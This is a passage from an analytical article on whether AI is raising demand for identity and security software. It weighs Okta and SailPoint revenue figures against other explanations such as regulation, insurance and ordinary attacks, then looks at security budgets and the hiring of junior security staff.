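If AI were transforming demand for identity software, the companies that sell it should be growing faster than before. The table shows year-over-year growth in figures published by Okta and its competitor SailPoint. Recurring revenue is the annual value of current subscriptions, and backlog is subscription revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned.

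| | October 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Okta, quarterly revenue | 12% | 12% (October) |
| Okta, subscription backlog | 17% | 17% (July) |
| SailPoint, recurring revenue | 28% | 25% (July) |

The 2025 figures come from Okta (2025) and SailPoint (2025). Neither company's growth has visibly sped up. Okta (2026) notes that handing more of its consulting work to partners will take about one percentage point off this year's revenue growth, so its underlying growth may have risen slightly. Percentage growth rates are also harder to maintain as companies get larger. Even so, the figures show no surge from AI.

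Okta closed twice as many deals for its AI agent product in the latest quarter as in all earlier periods combined, but McKinnon called it a "relatively small" part of the business. For the quarter to July, Okta credited its growth to its core identity products and, among newer products, mainly to governance software, which helps companies review who has access to what.

SailPoint gives a number. Its recurring revenue from products it considers AI-driven exceeded $70 million in July, out of a total of $1.231 billion, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026). That is about 6 percent of the total, but AI accounts for a larger share of growth. With growth of 25 percent, the total had risen by $246 million in a year:

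1,231 − 1,231 ÷ 1.25 = 246

Even if SailPoint gained the entire $70 million during that year, AI accounted for about 28 percent of the increase. Without AI, recurring revenue would still have grown by about 18 percent. If AI's share were the same for the IAM sales in Circana's records, it would account for about 6 of the 21 percentage points, and identity sales would have grown faster than other software sales even without AI.

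That estimate depends on what SailPoint labels "AI-driven". Such labels can make a company look better than it is, but they can also leave out some of AI's effect. Arun Shrestha, chief executive of BeyondID, told CRN that his firm had dozens of projects to modernise customers' identity systems in preparation for AI agents. Okta might record the resulting sales as ordinary identity software, even though the customer bought it because of AI.

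SailPoint expects this to change quickly. It is aiming for $2.1 billion in recurring revenue by its 2029 fiscal year, of which $800 million would be AI-driven. AI would then supply most of the growth between now and then:

(800 − 70) ÷ (2,100 − 1,231) = 0.84

The rest of the business would grow by only about 12 percent in total over roughly two and a half years. This is a company target, so it should carry less weight than reported revenue. But it suggests that SailPoint sees agents mainly as a future market, which makes sense because most American firms that use AI still use it only to help people with their tasks.

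### Prices, regulation, insurance and ordinary attacks

Circana's figures for security are growth in revenue, and Crosby gave no separate figure for prices. If IAM prices rose 8 percent, for example, the quantity sold rose only 12 percent:

1.21 ÷ 1.08 = 1.12

Sales of "Storage and Data Protection" rose 49.9 percent in Circana's July 2026 figures, but much of that increase probably came from sharply higher memory and storage prices rather than from greater demand for security.

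Regulation is a strong rival explanation in Europe. In the same few weeks that data security sales collapsed, Context recorded 25 percent growth in identity and management products, slightly more than Crosby's figure for IAM. It credited NIS2, a European Union cybersecurity law, and "zero trust", the practice of checking every access request, even those from inside the company's network. Joe Turner, Context's research director, called regulation one of the biggest drivers of security investment.

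NIS2 doesn't apply to a purely American business, so it can't explain much of Crosby's 21 percent. But similar growth on both sides of the Atlantic suggests a shared cause. Zero trust is a good candidate, and companies were adopting it before they had AI agents. AI is another, and Context cited it as one reason customers' systems were becoming more complex and harder to secure.

American companies face security rules too. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), based on a survey of about 1,000 people worldwide, reports that regulation's effect on security hiring rose from 40 to 95 percent. An increase that large is hard to believe unless the question or sample changed, but the direction fits Context's account.

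Cyber insurers also push companies to buy identity and security products. They commonly ask applicants whether staff need more than a password to log in and how the company protects its administrators' accounts. A company may buy identity and access management (IAM) software to get cover at a reasonable price. The software also satisfies regulators and guards against ordinary theft, so even the buyer might struggle to say how much of the spending was due to insurance.

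Ordinary attacks remain a good reason to buy identity products, though recent breach data give mixed support for this. According to Verizon, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, and this was the first time in the report's 19 years that software flaws were a more common way in than stolen credentials. Security Point Break (2026) adds that software flaws accounted for 20 percent a year earlier, and that stolen credentials fell to 13 percent, partly because Verizon had changed how it classifies some attacks. A company that looked only at how attackers get in might put new spending into fixing software instead of IAM.

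Identity controls matter more once an attacker is inside. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83 percent of incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges involved no software flaw. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, says attackers often rely on excessive permissions, misconfigured systems and stolen credentials. An old administrator account that nobody closed is a risk even at a company that doesn't use AI.

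AI systems have also become much better at hacking, which gives companies a reason to spend more on defence even if they use no AI themselves. In IBM's study, 85 percent of breached organisations planned to spend more on security tools and governance in response to threats from the most advanced AI models. Crosby gave a different reason for spending, which was that companies were investing so their own staff could use AI safely. Security sales could therefore keep growing even if AI adoption stalled. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents only up to October 2025, so it can't show what newer models have changed.

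### How long AI might keep raising security budgets

Security chiefs name AI as a reason to spend. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reports that AI had become the leading driver of new security investment, while overall budgets were barely growing. If so, companies pay for AI-related security partly by buying less of something else. Context saw the same pattern in its sales data, where sales of identity products grew while the security market as a whole shrank by 4.6 percent.

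Flat budgets are hard to reconcile with the 11.8 percent growth IDC projected in March. The figures may differ because a survey of security chiefs covers their own departments, while IDC tries to measure all security spending, including what other departments buy. Security chiefs may also have had less money to spend than IDC assumed.

The difference between new money and reallocated money matters to an MSP. If a client moved $20,000 of its spending with the MSP from network equipment to identity software, Crosby's claim that identity is growing would be true, but the MSP's total sales to that client would not change.

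In March 2026, the consulting firm BCG worked with the research company GLG to survey 302 security chiefs. According to BCG's summary, the chiefs expect AI adoption to raise security spending for another one to two years before budgets return to normal. The boost would then end between March 2027 and March 2028. SailPoint's plan, by contrast, depends on AI-related sales continuing to rise quickly until early 2029.

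The security chiefs, as buyers, have less reason to exaggerate than the seller, but they may underestimate how many agents they will have to manage. A company can finish a one-off cleanup of its permissions, but the work of managing agents won't end if it keeps adding them. Crosby's forecast of strong security demand through 2027 fits either view. But if the security chiefs are right, the boost to security demand would fade at about the time he expects hiring to recover, so resellers may not benefit from both at once.

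### Whether security spending creates jobs

Growing security sales might be expected to help the job market, but the effect would be small even in the best case. IDC puts American security spending at $150 billion in 2026. If it grew at the worldwide rate of 11.8 percent, the increase was about $16 billion:

150 − 150 ÷ 1.118 = 15.8

Much of that money buys software, and producing another copy of software takes few extra people. Even if all of it went to staff who cost $150,000 a year each, it would create about 105,000 jobs, roughly as many as the American economy added every six weeks on average in 2026.

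American employers are advertising fewer security jobs. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the staffing firm CyberSN, counts 235,786 postings from January to September, 26.4 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Postings are not the same as hires, since one advertisement can fill several jobs or none. But job openings nationwide fell far less, so a generally weak market doesn't explain the drop.

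The latest full study of the security workforce is slightly more encouraging about existing staff. The professional association ISC2 (2025) surveyed a record 16,029 security workers, of whom 36 percent reported budget cuts and 24 percent reported layoffs. Both figures were one percentage point lower than in 2024. Conditions had stopped getting worse, but security employment was not booming.

Employers increasingly want people who can work with AI. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group led by Cisco, found that 28.5 percent of security job postings in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2 percent a year earlier, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). If the same shares applied to CyberSN's American postings, the number asking for AI skills rose by about 48 percent:

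0.736 × 28.5 ÷ 14.2 = 1.48

The number that didn't ask for them fell by about 39 percent:

0.736 × 71.5 ÷ 85.8 = 0.61

This combines two sources that may define a security job differently, and employers can add "AI skills" to an advertisement without changing the job. Still, security workers without those skills appear to have far fewer openings.

Demand also differed greatly by seniority. SC Media reports that roles with senior titles grew by 65 percent and junior roles by 5.9 percent. That growth is hard to reconcile with the steep fall CyberSN reported, although the consortium covers seven countries. In a Cisco survey, employers most often said junior candidates lacked hands-on experience with AI agents (49 percent) and technical depth in security (48 percent). *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) also singles out the lag in entry-level hiring.

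AI does some security work itself. Half the breached organisations in IBM's study had deployed AI agents to hunt for threats, respond to attacks or contain them. Sorting through routine alerts is a traditional first job in security, and companies would try to automate such repetitive work early. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* reports that security workers generally saw AI as an opportunity rather than a threat to their jobs. They may be right about their own jobs, but the survey didn't include people who never got into the profession.

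The automation also creates work for experienced staff. ISC2 (2026) found that about two-thirds of participants in a later study were spending more time deciding when to trust or act on what AI produced. An experienced analyst can tell that an alert about a payroll system is harmless because the company runs payroll that night, but a beginner with the same AI tool may not know to ask about the payroll schedule.

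MSPs are well placed to gain from this. Context reported that sales of managed services grew 42 percent in Britain and Ireland and 72 percent in Germany, as customers without skilled staff hired outside firms to help them meet regulations. One team at an MSP can monitor dozens of clients, so the work may need fewer people than if every client hired its own analyst. The executives who heard Crosby speak could sell much more security in 2027 while hiring few beginners, which would make their firms part of the low-hire market he described.
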